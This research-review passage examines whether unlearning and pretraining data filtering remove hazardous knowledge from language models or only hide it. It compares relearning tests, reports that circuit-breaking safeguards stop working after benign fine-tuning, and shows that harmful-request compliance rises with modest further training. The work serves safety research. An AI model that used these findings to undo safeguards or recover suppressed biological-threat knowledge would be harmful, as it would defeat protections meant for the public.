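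Deeb and Roger argue that relearning speed means little without a baseline. If a model relearns a subject in 500 steps, it may have kept the knowledge, or the subject may be easy. They avoid this problem by testing the model on facts left out of the retraining. They first used an unlearning method to suppress a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of different historical events, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Learning the date of one event can't reveal the date of another, so any improvement beyond guessing must come from information still in the weights.

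They divided accuracy on the untaught facts by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, this ratio was at least 0.88 for every unlearning method they tried that did little damage to other abilities. These methods had therefore hidden most of the information rather than removed it.

The same test would also work on a tagged model. Researchers could choose facts that occur only in tagged documents, train the model on some of them without the tag, and test it on the rest. A filtered model given the same training should stay near chance on the untaught facts. If the tagged model scored well above chance on them, its weights already held those facts before this training.

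Slow relearning, however, doesn't establish that knowledge is absent, because a training method can also make a subject harder to learn. While pretraining some of their document-filtered medical models, Glarou and Jaggi occasionally ran a training step in reverse on part of the removed text, which pushes the model to predict it worse. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.03 billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens. The model with reversed steps needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many, even though it was the one that had processed some medical text during pretraining.

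The choice of target also matters, because a model may get better at predicting PubMed papers just by learning their layout, phrasing and common terms. Glarou and Jaggi compared the fine-tuned models with an unfiltered model that had no PubMed fine-tuning, so a filtered model could catch up partly by adapting to the format. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by giving both models the same extra training.

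### The filtered models of *Deep Ignorance*

*Deep Ignorance* reports the most extensive relearning test on filtered models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens with more scientific and instructional material. They wanted some of the models to lack knowledge related to biological threats, and tested for that knowledge using public multiple-choice questions that serve as a harmless stand-in.

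Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. This cut 8.4% of documents from the main stage and 9.4% from the final one. A weaker filter used the same rule in the main stage, but in the final stage a classifier reviewed the documents the rule had caught and restored many of them. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so they repeated some of the remaining text in training.

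| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, guessable questions removed | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |

Chance is 25% on all three tests, and the filtered models performed at about that level when they had to score each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers excluded 405 questions from the multiple-choice test because three other models had answered them correctly without seeing the question. A strongly filtered model scored 49% on those 405, so including them would have made it look more knowledgeable than it was.

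They also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were unused to exam questions. Training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice items raised the score on the remaining biology questions by about two percentage points in both the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model, so the gap between them barely changed.

O'Brien's team then measured relearning by training the models further on 24,453 papers about the removed subject. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models withstood substantially more of this training than models with safeguards added after pretraining, but they show the scores only in charts.

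Further training on unrelated text distinguishes hidden knowledge from missing knowledge more clearly, because it can't teach the answers. Training the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia articles didn't change their scores on the removed subject. The team also tested models that had trained on the full data and then undergone circuit breaking, a fine-tuning method that disrupts a model's activations on unwanted subjects. With the same Wikipedia training, this safeguard quickly stopped working, so these models must still have stored the information.

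The 305 million tokens in this test are about 3,000 times the 0.10 million that Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model needed. At the average length of the papers in *Deep Ignorance*, 0.10 million tokens is only about 16 papers, which can teach a model what medical prose looks like but not much medicine. The models and subjects also differ, but much of the gap probably arises because one test measured text prediction and the other measured answers to questions.

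The filtered models could still use the removed information when it was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on the filtered subject and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, as did the unfiltered model. They had therefore kept enough language and general biology to find the answer in a technical passage. This result shows reading comprehension rather than expertise, because the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract.

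Filtering had much less effect on compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien's team tested two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, one pretrained on text filtered for toxicity and other harms. Further training on 3,900 examples made both comply more often, and on average the filtered model was only slightly more resistant. It was also considerably more likely to comply when the prompt contained examples of compliance. The researchers suspect that filtering is effective against precise facts, which come from few documents, but not against general tendencies such as rudeness or obedience. Results from two small models can't establish this, but it is consistent with the difference between producing a threat and explaining a bone cyst.

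### Predictions for tagged models

If tagging only hides knowledge, a tagged model without its marker would write much like a filtered model but contain the same knowledge as an untagged one. Probes on it should do as well as probes on the untagged model, and it should relearn removed facts much faster than the filtered model.

Tagging might also weaken the model's representation of unmarked flagged text, as the experiments with artificial grammars suggest for short inputs. A steering vector computed from unmarked toxic and harmless posts would then work poorly, because the activations hardly separate the two. A vector computed from the tag's effect should still work, since the model has learned to respond to the tag. A strong tag vector and a weak vector from unmarked posts would therefore indicate that the model could still write toxic text but recognised it less well. Further training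 might then quickly make the tagged mode the default, but limiting that mode to hostile contexts would be harder.

In the table, ✓ means researchers have measured that cell for at least one kind of flagged content, and (✓) means they have measured only a substitute, such as grammar labels or web page quality. The steering rows have no marks because Li and colleagues steered their models away from toxicity, not towards it. The relearning marks come from studies of biology, medicine and harmful requests.

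| Measurement | Filtered model | Untagged model | Tagged model, if tagging only hides knowledge | Tagged model, if it also weakens the representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for flagged text, without a marker | Slightly less accurate than on the untagged model ✓ | Accurate ✓ | As accurate as on the untagged model (✓) | Less accurate, mainly on short texts (✓) |
| Probe for kinds of flagged text | Much less accurate than on the untagged model ✓ | Accurate ✓ | As accurate as on the untagged model | Less accurate than on the untagged model |
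| Steering with a vector from unmarked texts | More flagged vocabulary, few correct facts | More flagged vocabulary, with facts the model has stored | Same as the untagged model | Weak effect |
| Steering with the tag vector | Little effect if the tag is a new token | Little effect if the tag is a new token | Strong effect | Strong effect |
| Further training on unmarked flagged text | Slow for facts, fast for style and compliance ✓ | Already at the target level ✓ | Fast for both facts and style | Fast, but flagged text also appears in harmless contexts |
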